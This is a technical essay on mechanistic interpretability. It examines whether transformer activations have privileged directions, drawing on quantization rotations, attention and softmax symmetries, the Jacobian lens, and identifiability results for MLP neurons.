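*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied a randomized Hadamard matrix to the whole residual stream and merged it into the weights. It also added rotations inside the attention and MLP layers. With 8 bits, the perplexity of Llama-2 7B rose only from 5.47 to 5.50. With 4 bits for weights, activations and stored keys and values, it was 6.10, compared with 83.12 for SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates without rotating them. Llama-2 70B averaged 75.98% accuracy on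 six tasks, compared with 77.07% at full precision.

The choice of rotation turned out to matter. A random orthogonal matrix gave the 7B model a perplexity of 7.45 instead of 6.10. Later methods therefore fit the rotation to the activations. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, train it to spread the entries more uniformly. Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (2026), in *ConQuR*, look for a rotation that makes all entries of each vector as close as possible to the same size. They compared the methods on nine tasks, again with 4 bits throughout:

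| Model | Full precision | QuaRot | DartQuant | ConQuR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 61.2% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 64.3% | 62.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.0% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 72.7% | 57.6% | 67.6% | 68.1% |

In exact arithmetic, all these rotations would leave the network's output unchanged, so the gap of more than ten points for Llama-3 70B comes from rounding. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, much like an activation function, so it gives the four-bit network privileged axes that the function it approximates lacks.

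### Independently trained models

If the architecture has no preferred orientation, training runs that start from different random weights could end up in unrelated coordinates. McCann concluded this from rotations R fitted between a reference Pythia-70m model and eight others, all with 512-dimensional streams. At seven points in the stream, McCann subtracted the mean from each model's activations on the same text and used a singular value decomposition to find the best-fitting R exactly.

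The 56 fitted matrices were an average distance of 31.99 from the identity, and the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of their eigenvalues and that of random rotations was 0.0027. Neither number gives any information about the coordinate axes.

The models' coordinates are not the same set in a different order. The closest permutation to R was still at a distance of 29.6, and McCann attributes what closeness there is to the search, since the best of many permutations will be slightly closer to any matrix.

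With the rotation, the reference model's sparse autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations, but its individual features were still far from matching. McCann compared when each feature was active in the reference model and in another model, and found that the rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer.

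The starting point seems to determine much of the orientation. McCann found that the rotation between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one training run was only a distance of 16.8 from the identity, but measured this for a single model and layer. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in place.

McCann's study is the work of one independent researcher, and its largest models have 70 million parameters. The only other model, a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters trained on sequences of brackets, gave similar results. The fitting method returns an orthogonal matrix whatever the data, so it cannot rule out that a more general matrix would fit better. Pythia also uses LayerNorm, so an exact symmetry between two Pythia models would have to send the all-ones direction to itself or its opposite, which a uniformly random rotation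 would not do. The eigenvalue test would not detect this constraint because it affects only one direction in 512.

Theus and colleagues provide some independent support from a different kind of experiment. Averaging the weights of two separately trained transformers normally produces a much worse model. They first aligned the two models by applying a single orthogonal matrix to the whole residual stream and reordering neurons and attention heads. They could then interpolate linearly between the two sets of weights with little or no increase in loss, both for GPT-2 models and for vision transformers. They did not test whether the orthogonal matrix was random, so the evidence for that part of McCann's claim still comes only from the small models.

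## What attention and the output softmax can single out

A transformer applies the softmax in every attention head, to the scores that compare positions, and once at the end, to the scores of the tokens in its vocabulary. We cannot mix the neurons of an MLP layer because the activation function acts on each neuron's input separately. The softmax does not prevent us from mixing the coordinates inside an attention head, because it acts only after the head has multiplied matching entries of a query and a key and added up the products.

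### The attention score as a bilinear form

Let x_t and x_s be the normalized residual vectors at positions t and s, and let d_h be the length of the head's queries and keys. The score is

(W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_s)/√d_h = x_tᵀ Ω x_s/√d_h, where Ω = W_QᵀW_K.

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The matrix Ω is d × d, but its rank is at most d_h.

Adding the same number c to all of a query's scores doesn't change its attention weights, because it multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, and dividing by their sum cancels this factor. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this as the translation symmetry of the softmax. A bias added to every key changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so it has no effect unless the head rotates its keys by position, as described below.

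The query and key matrices affect the attention weights only through Ω, so we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, without changing those weights. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), so their inner product is 5. If Λ doubles the first coordinate of every query, Λ⁻ᵀ halves the first coordinate of every key. The vectors become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and their inner product is still 5, but their cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

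We can also change the basis of the values. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through the product W_O W_V, so we can replace W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ for any invertible B. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) cites an earlier theorem that the only other symmetry is reordering the heads. The theorem requires each head's four matrices to have full rank and no two heads to have the same Ω, which is true of almost all weights.

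Measurements made inside a head can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function. Kim scaled each head's query weights by a constant and its key weights by the inverse, which changes the size of their gradients, and then pruned the heads ranked lowest by gradient. Two versions of one text classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Each lost 22 heads, four of which differed between the versions. After pruning, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%.

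Yao and colleagues similarly point out that KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys whose cosines with other keys are high, would discard different tokens in two equivalent networks. They suggest comparing two keys k₁ and k₂ by the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q that occur in practice. This is the mean squared change in the unscaled attention score when one key replaces the other, and re-basing doesn't affect it.

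### Rotary position encoding

Most recent language models use rotary position encoding, which divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair spans a plane with its own speed of rotation. If R(τ) is the combined rotation for two tokens τ positions apart, the unscaled score becomes qᵀR(τ)k. If we replace q with Λq and k with Λ′k, the score stays the same for all queries, keys and distances only if

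ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ.

At τ = 0 there is no rotation, so Λ′ must be Λ⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting this gives R(τ)Λ⁻ᵀ = Λ⁻ᵀR(τ), so Λ⁻ᵀ must commute with every rotation R(τ). A matrix that moves a vector into a plane with a different rotation speed doesn't commute with them, because the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the move. A matrix that stretches a plane in only one direction doesn't commute with them either. If all the speeds differ, the only remaining changes of basis rotate each plane and scale it uniformly.

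Tran and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the layer's only symmetries are again these changes, reordering the heads and changing the basis of the values. A head with 128-dimensional queries, keys and values has the following free parameters.

| Part of the head | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 16,384 (any invertible matrix) | 128 (a rotation and a scale for each of 64 planes) |
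| Values and outputs | 16,384 (any invertible matrix) | 16,384 (any invertible matrix) |

In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the heads in such a group must also share one rotation of the values.

Rotary encoding thus singles out certain planes in the space of queries and keys, but no direction within a plane. Cosines between keys are still arbitrary because each plane can be rescaled independently. Each plane also corresponds to a subspace of the residual stream with at most two dimensions, spanned by the two rows of W_Q that produce the query's coordinates in that plane. The remaining symmetries leave this subspace unchanged.

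### What a head identifies

An attention head singles out the subspaces of the residual stream that it reads from and writes to. The rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V span the subspaces that affect its queries, keys and values, and the columns of W_O span the one it writes to. Changing the basis of the head's internal spaces changes the individual rows and columns but not their spans. In Llama-2 7B, each of these subspaces has up to 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The model has 1,024 heads, so their query subspaces have about 131,000 dimensions in total and must overlap heavily. Attention therefore singles out an overcomplete collection of subspaces, which is weaker than singling out an overcomplete set of directions.

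A head also identifies Ω itself, which says how the query and key subspaces are matched. But Ω doesn't say which features are responsible. Suppose a head attends when the query contains feature f₁ and the key contains g₁, or when they contain f₂ and g₂. Then

Ω = f₁g₁ᵀ + f₂g₂ᵀ = ½(f₁ + f₂)(g₁ + g₂)ᵀ + ½(f₁ − f₂)(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ.

The second expression describes a head that matches mixtures of the features. Both expressions give the same score for every pair of tokens, so the softmax output is the same for both.

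The singular value decomposition picks out one such description by writing

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the vectors uₖ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so do the vectors vₖ. If the singular values σₖ are all different, the pairs of vectors are unique up to a shared sign. If f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors and so are g₁ and g₂, the example above has two equal singular values, and the decomposition doesn't choose between the two descriptions.

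Whether vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, so a general change of basis in the stream would produce different singular vectors for the same computation. If we first fold RMSNorm's gains into the weights, the inner product it fixes gives the singular vectors a definite meaning. Even then, they are special because of how we chose to factor Ω, and whether they match the network's features is an empirical question.

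### Singular vectors and interpretable features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, first studied this in a small model whose features they could observe directly. They added an attention head to an autoencoder that stored 20 features in ten dimensions, and trained the head to attend when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, Ω had only one large singular value, and its two singular vectors lay along those two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors.

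The larger experiment avoided the ambiguity of equal singular values because the 20 pairs had target scores that fell steadily from 26 to 7. Training could also move the features, and those that mattered to the head became perpendicular to the others. In a language model, many heads use the same features, so the features may not be able to become perpendicular in this way.

A theorem in the same paper shows what to expect otherwise. If a head has to detect a single pair of features, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key, the trained Ω has singular vectors proportional to

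S_X⁻¹x₁ and S_Y⁻¹y₁,

where S_X is the sum of fᵢfᵢᵀ over all features that can occur in the query token, and S_Y is the same for the key token. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that many features share, so that the head responds less to features that overlap with its target. The singular vectors are therefore reading directions, and they coincide with the feature directions in general only if the features are spread evenly. In the small model the difference was moderate. When Franco and colleagues made the features about as uneven as sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, the mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

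The features in real language models are unknown, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms σₖ(x_t·uₖ)(vₖ·x_s) should account for the score. They examined heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In the Pythia heads, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for how far the score exceeded the average for other tokens. This count somewhat overstates sparsity, because a few positive terms can reach the total while negative terms cancel the remaining positive ones. But a separate measure of sparsity, which ignores signs, also improved during training, and the improvement disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values.

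This is good evidence that the activations are related to the singular vectors of these heads in a way that they are not to random directions. It is weaker evidence that each singular vector is a feature. Some heads did not show strong sparsity, and the study did not directly examine features in real models. It does cite earlier work, some by the same researchers, in which singular vectors were interpretable and affected behaviour. A head also has at most d_h pairs of singular vectors, and when the small model's head had to detect more than d_h pairs of features, some features shared singular vectors.

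### The output softmax

At the end of the network, the probability of token y is

p(y) = exp(u_y·x) / Σ_z exp(u_z·x),

where x is now the final normalized activation vector and u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for token y. As with any linear reader, we can replace x with Ax and every row u_y with A⁻ᵀu_y without changing the scores u_y·x, so every probability stays the same. Adding one fixed vector to all the rows also makes no difference, since it changes all the scores equally.

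Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that under one condition two models with the same probabilities can differ only by a linear map. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

log p(y) − log p(z) = (u_y − u_z)·x.

Let x* and u* be the corresponding vectors in a second model with the same output probabilities and the same dimension d. Then (u*_y − u*_z)·x* = (u_y − u_z)·x for every pair of tokens. Choose d pairs whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and stack these differences as the rows of the matrices L and L*. This gives L*x* = Lx, and therefore

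x* = (L*)⁻¹Lx.

The matrix (L*)⁻¹L is the same for every input. Lee and Kondor's similar proof started from equal scores, whereas this one needs only equal probabilities. Having d independent differences requires at least d + 1 tokens. A language model's vocabulary is easily large enough, but for a classifier with ten classes, this method could determine at most nine dimensions of the last layer.

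Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop this condition in *All or None* and allow the two models to have different dimensions. If, for example, the differences between unembedding rows span only a plane in a three-dimensional space, the component of x perpendicular to that plane has no effect on the probabilities, so it can vary between equivalent models in any way, including nonlinearly. They prove that the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities are still related by an invertible linear map.

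The theorem helps explain why different language models have similar linear structure. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel. Marconato and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such properties hold in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. But an invertible linear map can send any basis to any other, so identifying a representation up to such a map does not identify a basis.

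Both theorems concern the last layer and assume exactly equal probabilities. Roeder and colleagues also report experiments in which the representations of separately trained networks came closer to being linear transformations of each other as data, network size and training time increased.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch use the freedom to choose A to define what they call a causal inner product, which is meant to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, a word can change from masculine to feminine without changing from English to French. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, they replace each unembedding row u_y with A(u_y − ū), where ū is a fixed vector, and each final activation x with A⁻ᵀx. The inner product also puts the direction used to read a concept in the same space as the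 direction added to x to change it, so they can compare the two.

In practice they choose the A that whitens the rows, making them vary equally in all directions. If C is the covariance matrix of the rows, the inner product of two reading directions r and r′ becomes rᵀC⁻¹r′. This inner product has the advantage of being the same in all equivalent models, because when the basis changes, the change in C cancels the changes in r and r′. However, it gives a rare token the same weight as a common one, and adding tokens to the vocabulary would change it. It also generally differs from the inner product that normalization uses.

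Later work using the same approach reported that categories form regular shapes called polytopes and that concepts in a hierarchy are perpendicular in a specific way. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained the same shapes from random concepts, and the same perpendicularity from random and even opposite ones. They explain that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. The polytopes and perpendicularity therefore cannot confirm that the inner product reflects how concepts relate, though this does not show that another inner product would be better.

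### Directions with names

The output has labels, which attention heads lack. For any A, one row of the new unembedding matrix still gives the score for "Paris", and swapping it with the row for "London" would change the model's predictions. The unembedding rows are therefore a labeled set of reading directions, up to adding the same vector to every row. The set is also overcomplete. Llama 3 8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 reading directions per dimension.

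This is compatible with the result that the size of a small response can single out at most d axes, because that limit applies when we combine all the outputs into one number. If we know which output is which, we can look at each token's score separately.

The rows apply only to the final activation vector. A common way to read earlier layers, the logit lens, is to use the same rows there anyway, which works poorly far from the output because the layers in between change how the model represents things. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a correction called the Jacobian lens. For layer ℓ they compute

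J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t,

the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the stream at position t and layer ℓ alters the final stream at the same or a later position t′. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts. If U is the unembedding matrix, each row of UJ_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ with a token as its label. It measures how much, on average, moving the activation vector that way makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

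The readouts often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At one token partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers, then "seven" at later ones, and then the next token of the sentence. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts were mostly uninterpretable.

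Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of an activation vector these directions explain by approximating the vector as a sum of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative coefficients. The set of all such sums, which they call the J-space, is not a linear subspace, and the lens vectors together may span the whole stream. The approximation accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer.

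These shares depend on the choice of inner product, because variance is a squared length. The approximation also treats reading directions as components, although a direction that raises the score of "nine" may not be the direction in which the model represents nine.

The small J-space component nevertheless had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the item's vector for another item's and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. Swapping lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials. The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors, obtained from the model's activations when someone asks about the concept, into two parts. Swapping the part in the J-space succeeded in 59% of trials, although that part contained a median of only 6–7% of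 the variance. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same length, succeeded in 5%.

Some of this difference follows from the method. To first order, moving along a score's derivative raises that score more than moving the same distance in any other direction, so lens vectors should be good at changing which words the model produces. Two other findings are more informative. Suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but made complex internal reasoning harder, and lens vectors interacted with the weights of more components than other vectors did. These findings suggest that later layers use many of these directions for more than choosing the next word.

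### Why the vocabulary is not a feature basis

A fixed direction for each token can capture only part of what the later layers respond to, because the response depends on the context. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) calculated the derivative of a token's score at individual activation vectors. Halfway through the 32-layer OLMo3-7B, the Jacobian lens vector for a token was on average 77° from the actual derivative, compared with about 89° for a random direction. This comparison slightly understates the lens's accuracy because the lens also averages over effects on later positions, but no other fixed direction would do much better.

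Let b̄ be the average of the derivatives of one token's score in different contexts, each rescaled to length 1. The mean cosine between a fixed unit vector r and these derivatives is r·b̄, which is at most the length of b̄. Over many contexts, the squared length of b̄ is the average cosine between derivatives from two different contexts. Gu and colleagues found that at mid-depth, the mean cosine for a fixed direction can be at most 0.35 in OLMo3-7B and 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B. When they let the direction vary with the context, by passing each activation vector through the remaining layers with one round of attention to earlier positions, the mean cosine rose to 0.97 in both models. The later layers therefore single out a direction for each token, but that direction is largely different in each context.

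The vocabulary would not be a feature basis even with a perfect lens. It is overcomplete, and it depends on the tokenizer, which may give one concept a single token and split another into several. The basic Jacobian lens has no vector for a concept that needs more than one token.

A model can also use a property without using the direction for the word that names it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly answered with an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens readouts anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text. The model must have represented the grammatical property in both cases, since its answers depended on it, but it represented the property along the direction labelled "adjective" only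 in the second case.

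## What MLP neurons reveal about the directions they read

The neurons of an MLP layer read another overcomplete set of directions, usually four for every dimension of the residual stream. Unlike the rows of the unembedding matrix, these directions have no labels. But we can use the effect of each neuron's activation function on the layer's output to recover the direction the neuron reads.

### Kinks in a ReLU layer

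A layer of ReLU neurons computes

MLP(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + constant,

where wⱼ is the reading direction of neuron j, bⱼ is its bias and vⱼ is the column of W₂ that it adds to the stream. A neuron switches on where w·x + b = 0. This equation describes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, and w is perpendicular to it. On one side of the hyperplane the neuron contributes nothing. On the other side it adds the term vwᵀ to the layer's matrix of derivatives. All the other neurons have the same slope on both sides, except where their own hyperplanes cross this one. The derivative therefore jumps by exactly vwᵀ, and every row of that matrix is a multiple of w.

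For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + 3ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4). Near the point (2, 1), the slope is (1, 0) below the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 and (4, 6) above it. The difference is (3, 6), so the second neuron reads along (1, 2). We can't tell from the jump whether this neuron has reading direction (1, 2) and output weight 3, or reading direction (3, 6) and output weight 1. We also can't tell which side of the line it is active on, since 3ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 4) produces the same jump. The two versions differ by a linear function, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so only the rest of the layer can determine the sign of the reading direction.

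In a transformer, x in these formulas is the activation vector after normalization. If x instead denotes the vector before RMSNorm, the neuron's threshold is w·x + b·rms(x) = 0, which is a flat surface only if the bias b is zero.

An interpretability researcher can look up w in the weights. Recovering it from the function is useful because it shows that w isn't an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights, as it would be if another matrix followed W₁ directly.

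### Curvature in a smooth layer

GELU and other smooth activation functions have no kinks, but they do have curvature. For a single output f, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

H(x) = v₁σ″(w₁·x + b₁)w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂σ″(w₂·x + b₂)w₂w₂ᵀ + …

The matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ stay fixed as x changes, and only their coefficients vary. For GELU, σ″ is 0.80 when the neuron's input is 0 and about −0.03 when it is 3, so most of a neuron's curvature lies near its threshold.

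This structure makes the reading directions recoverable. For one hidden layer, *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) describes building a space of matrices whose rank-one basis elements are the products wⱼwⱼᵀ, and then recovering the weights from those elements. A second hidden layer makes this harder because the Hessian then also contains products of two different reading directions.

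The method fails for a single output if σ(t) = t². The second derivative of t² is 2 everywhere, so the Hessian is the same matrix at every x and yields only the sum of the terms vⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. Many sets of directions have the same sum. For instance,

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

so two neurons that read along the coordinate axes and two that read along the diagonals compute the same function. This is the quadratic-form limit again.

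Several outputs can remove the ambiguity. If a layer outputs x₁² and x₂² separately, each output has its own Hessian, and the two Hessians together determine both reading directions. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a deep polynomial network has unique weights depends on the degree of the activation function relative to the layer widths, and that higher degrees help. According to *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), for almost every polynomial activation of high enough degree, the function of a network without biases determines its weights up to the order of the neurons, provided no neuron is inactive or duplicates another. Two months earlier, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) had proved this for one hidden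 layer, but its result for most deeper networks relied on an unproved conjecture.

The quadratic case is fairly close to real models. Without its activation function, a neuron in a gated MLP computes (g·x)(u·x), which is quadratic. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a Llama-style transformer with 34 million parameters kept nearly the same perplexity when its activation functions were ablated. In such a network, the reading directions would have to come from each layer's many separate outputs.

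### Recovering a whole network

The same reasoning extends to deep networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that recovers weights and biases by querying only a network's output. Kinks from the first layer form complete hyperplanes in input space, whereas kinks from later layers generally bend. The number of hyperplanes gives the number of neurons in the first layer, and their equations give those neurons' weights and biases.

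Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that this kind of uniqueness is possible in nearly every ReLU architecture. If the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there is an open set of weights that the network's function determines, except for the order of the hidden neurons and one positive scale factor for each. Because the set is open, it also includes all weights close enough to any of its members. The number of degrees of freedom in the architecture's functions is therefore its number of parameters minus its number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters and 10 degrees of freedom.

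Not all weights belong to this set. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks in which no neuron can be removed but the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) studies symmetries that span at least three layers and no combination of changes within single layers can reproduce. By contrast, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) cites a result that, under a few generic conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same weights up to reordering and changes of sign.

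These theorems concern plain stacks of layers, without attention or normalization. They also assume that we know the output for every input, but a language model's activations only ever occupy a small part of its activation space.

### Animals and dogs with nonlinear readers

Recall the layer that represents "animal" by p = (1, 0) and "dog" by c = (0, 1), so that a cat is (1, 0) and a dog is (1, 1). A linear reader could not distinguish the dictionary {p, c} from {p, p + c}. Suppose the reader is now

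f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

The interaction f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v) + f(0) is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for p and c. For p and p + c, it is f(2, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) = 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5. The effects of "animal" and "dog" on the reader's output add, but those of "animal" and "whole dog" do not, and this favours the basis {p, c}.

The difference appears only at the input (2, 1), an animal and a whole dog added together, which the data never contain. Computing the interaction between p and c has a similar problem, because it requires the output for (0, 1), a dog that isn't an animal.

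A single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), gives no reason to prefer either dictionary, because the interaction is 1 both for p and c and for p and p + c. The kink lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and identifies only the neuron's reading direction, (1, 1). Moving along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), does not change the neuron's output, so (1, −1) has no interaction with any other vector. A dictionary could therefore pair (1, −1) with p, c or p + c, and in each case this neuron would show no interaction between the two entries.

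On the inputs that occur, both readers behave exactly like linear ones:

| Reader | Interaction of p and c | Interaction of p and p + c | Outputs for (0, 0), the cat and the dog | Linear reader with the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | x₂ |

The second row is especially misleading because someone who saw only these three inputs could conclude that the neuron reads "dog" along (0, 1), when it reads along (1, 1). Features that varied in strength would help, but inputs along a single line through the threshold would reveal only where the kink is. Finding the hyperplane's orientation requires inputs that spread out in every direction around the threshold.

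### When two networks must have the same neurons

If kinks belong to the function, two networks that compute related functions should have related kinks. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this into a theorem about two networks, A and B, that perform the same task. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) that loses no information converts A's neuron inputs into B's for every input in the task. They are strongly aligned if the input to each neuron in A is a multiple of the input to one neuron in B.

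The theorem says that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces every used neuron in the earlier layer to match a neuron of its own in the other network. A ReLU neuron is used if it meets two conditions:

- The task's inputs cross its threshold, with examples on both sides arbitrarily close to some part of the hyperplane that no other neuron shares.
- Its output weights are not all zero.

The proof for ReLU relies on the jump in slope at each neuron's threshold. B's next layer is an affine function of A's that loses no information. Such a map can't remove or create kinks, so the two networks must have kinks in the same places. Two neurons whose thresholds coincide have proportional inputs. For softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, the proof compares second derivatives along a line through the space. Each neuron produces a bump in the second derivative, and the widths and positions of the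 bumps determine which neurons match.

Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which the layer can achieve a given loss on the task, and let d_ℓ be the number of neurons it has in network A. If A achieves that loss,

share of neurons that match ≥ m/d_ℓ.

For a layer of 3,072 neurons and a task that needs at least 2,400 of them, the share would be at least 78%. But nobody has measured m for a real task. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d_ℓ to often be moderate or high, and suggest estimating it by pruning neurons or narrowing a layer until performance falls.

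Real networks are never exactly aligned, so the paper also proves an approximate version, in which the guaranteed share falls as the alignment errors grow. How fast it falls depends on a constant that the proof shows is positive but doesn't calculate, so we can't say how small the errors must be for the theorem to guarantee anything about a particular pair of networks. This may explain why the theorem is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that the neurons of separately trained image classifiers match poorly. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment in which such networks were close to linearly aligned just before each activation function and much less so just after it. If every neuron had matched a neuron in the other network up to a positive factor, the ReLU would have preserved the alignment.

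Another theorem in the paper doesn't assume alignment at both layers. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that every neuron has a distinguishable effect, then weak alignment at the last layer implies strong alignment at all earlier ones. The exceptions form a set of weights with zero volume. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly, though, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to produce these exceptions.

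For transformers, an appendix proves that if the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer are weakly aligned between two models, the layer's used hidden neurons must match. This result does not extend to the coordinates of the residual stream. A proposition shows this for an idealized class of networks in which any invertible matrix R can re-express the stream. If model B's stream is Rx wherever model A's is x, the two streams are perfectly aligned in the weak sense. But a coordinate of B's stream can match a coordinate of A's only if a row of R has a single nonzero entry, and a typical R has no such row.

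Actual transformers don't belong to this idealized class, since normalization restricts R to rotations and reflections. The conclusion still holds, because a typical rotation has no such row either. Each neuron's reading direction carries over from A to B, re-expressed in B's coordinates. The theorem therefore supports the idea that an MLP singles out a set of reading directions in the stream, possibly more than d of them, and gives no special role to the stream's coordinates.

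LayerNorm complicates the argument that alignment spreads backwards through a transformer. Yamins and Nayebi give an example of two MLP layers, each with a skip connection, whose outputs agree exactly even though no affine map relates their inputs. The inputs differ by a multiple of the all-ones vector, which LayerNorm discards, and a pair of neurons with opposite signs cancels the difference afterwards. They show that such failures are exceptional only under additional assumptions about the family of networks.

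### Counting the constraints

The counts below show how many directions a model's neurons could single out, based on the model's dimensions. They cover several models studied by Balogh (2026) in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* and Whipp (2026) in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*. Llama-160m has a gated MLP, so each of its neurons counts twice.

| Model | Dimensions of the stream | Reading directions in one MLP | MLP layers | Total | Total per dimension |
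|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 4,096 | 24 | 98,304 | 96 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 10,240 | 32 | 327,680 | 128 |
| Llama-160m | 768 | 6,144 | 12 | 73,728 | 96 |

The totals overstate how many neurons read any one activation vector. Only the next MLP reads the vector nearly unchanged. A neuron ten layers later reads the vector plus everything the layers in between have added, and those additions depend on the vector.

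We have no reliable estimate of the number of features to compare with these counts. Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary before training, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in the stream is too large to be a useful limit. With eight entries per dimension, a dictionary for GPT-2 Medium would have 8,192 entries, twice the number of reading directions in one MLP. Even if every neuron in that layer read exactly one feature, and each read a different feature, half of the features would have no neuron of their own. But all 24 layers together have 12 reading directions per entry, so the number of reading directions alone does not rule out that the network determines its features.

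The larger difficulty is that a reading direction need not correspond to a feature. If x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, the neuron receives

w·x = a₁(w·f₁) + a₂(w·f₂) + …

The kink determines w but not how to divide w·x among features. For example, the neuron with reading direction (1, 1) has weights of 1 and 1 on the features {p, c}, or 1 and 2 on the features {p, p + c}, and both pairs of weights describe its input exactly.

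The problem gets worse in a larger space. Suppose a stream of 1,024 dimensions has 8,192 features in random directions, each of length 1. If a neuron reads along one feature, its reading direction has an inner product of 1 with that feature and typically about 0.03, positive or negative, with each of the others. A researcher might reasonably guess that this direction is a feature. If the neuron instead reads the sum of 100 features, rescaled to length 1, the inner product with each of them is only about 0.1. A researcher who already had the dictionary could pick out most of these features, but one who had only w could not find any of them, because infinitely many other sets of 100 directions have the same sum. Combining neurons helps only if the researcher makes a further assumption, such as that each neuron reads few features.

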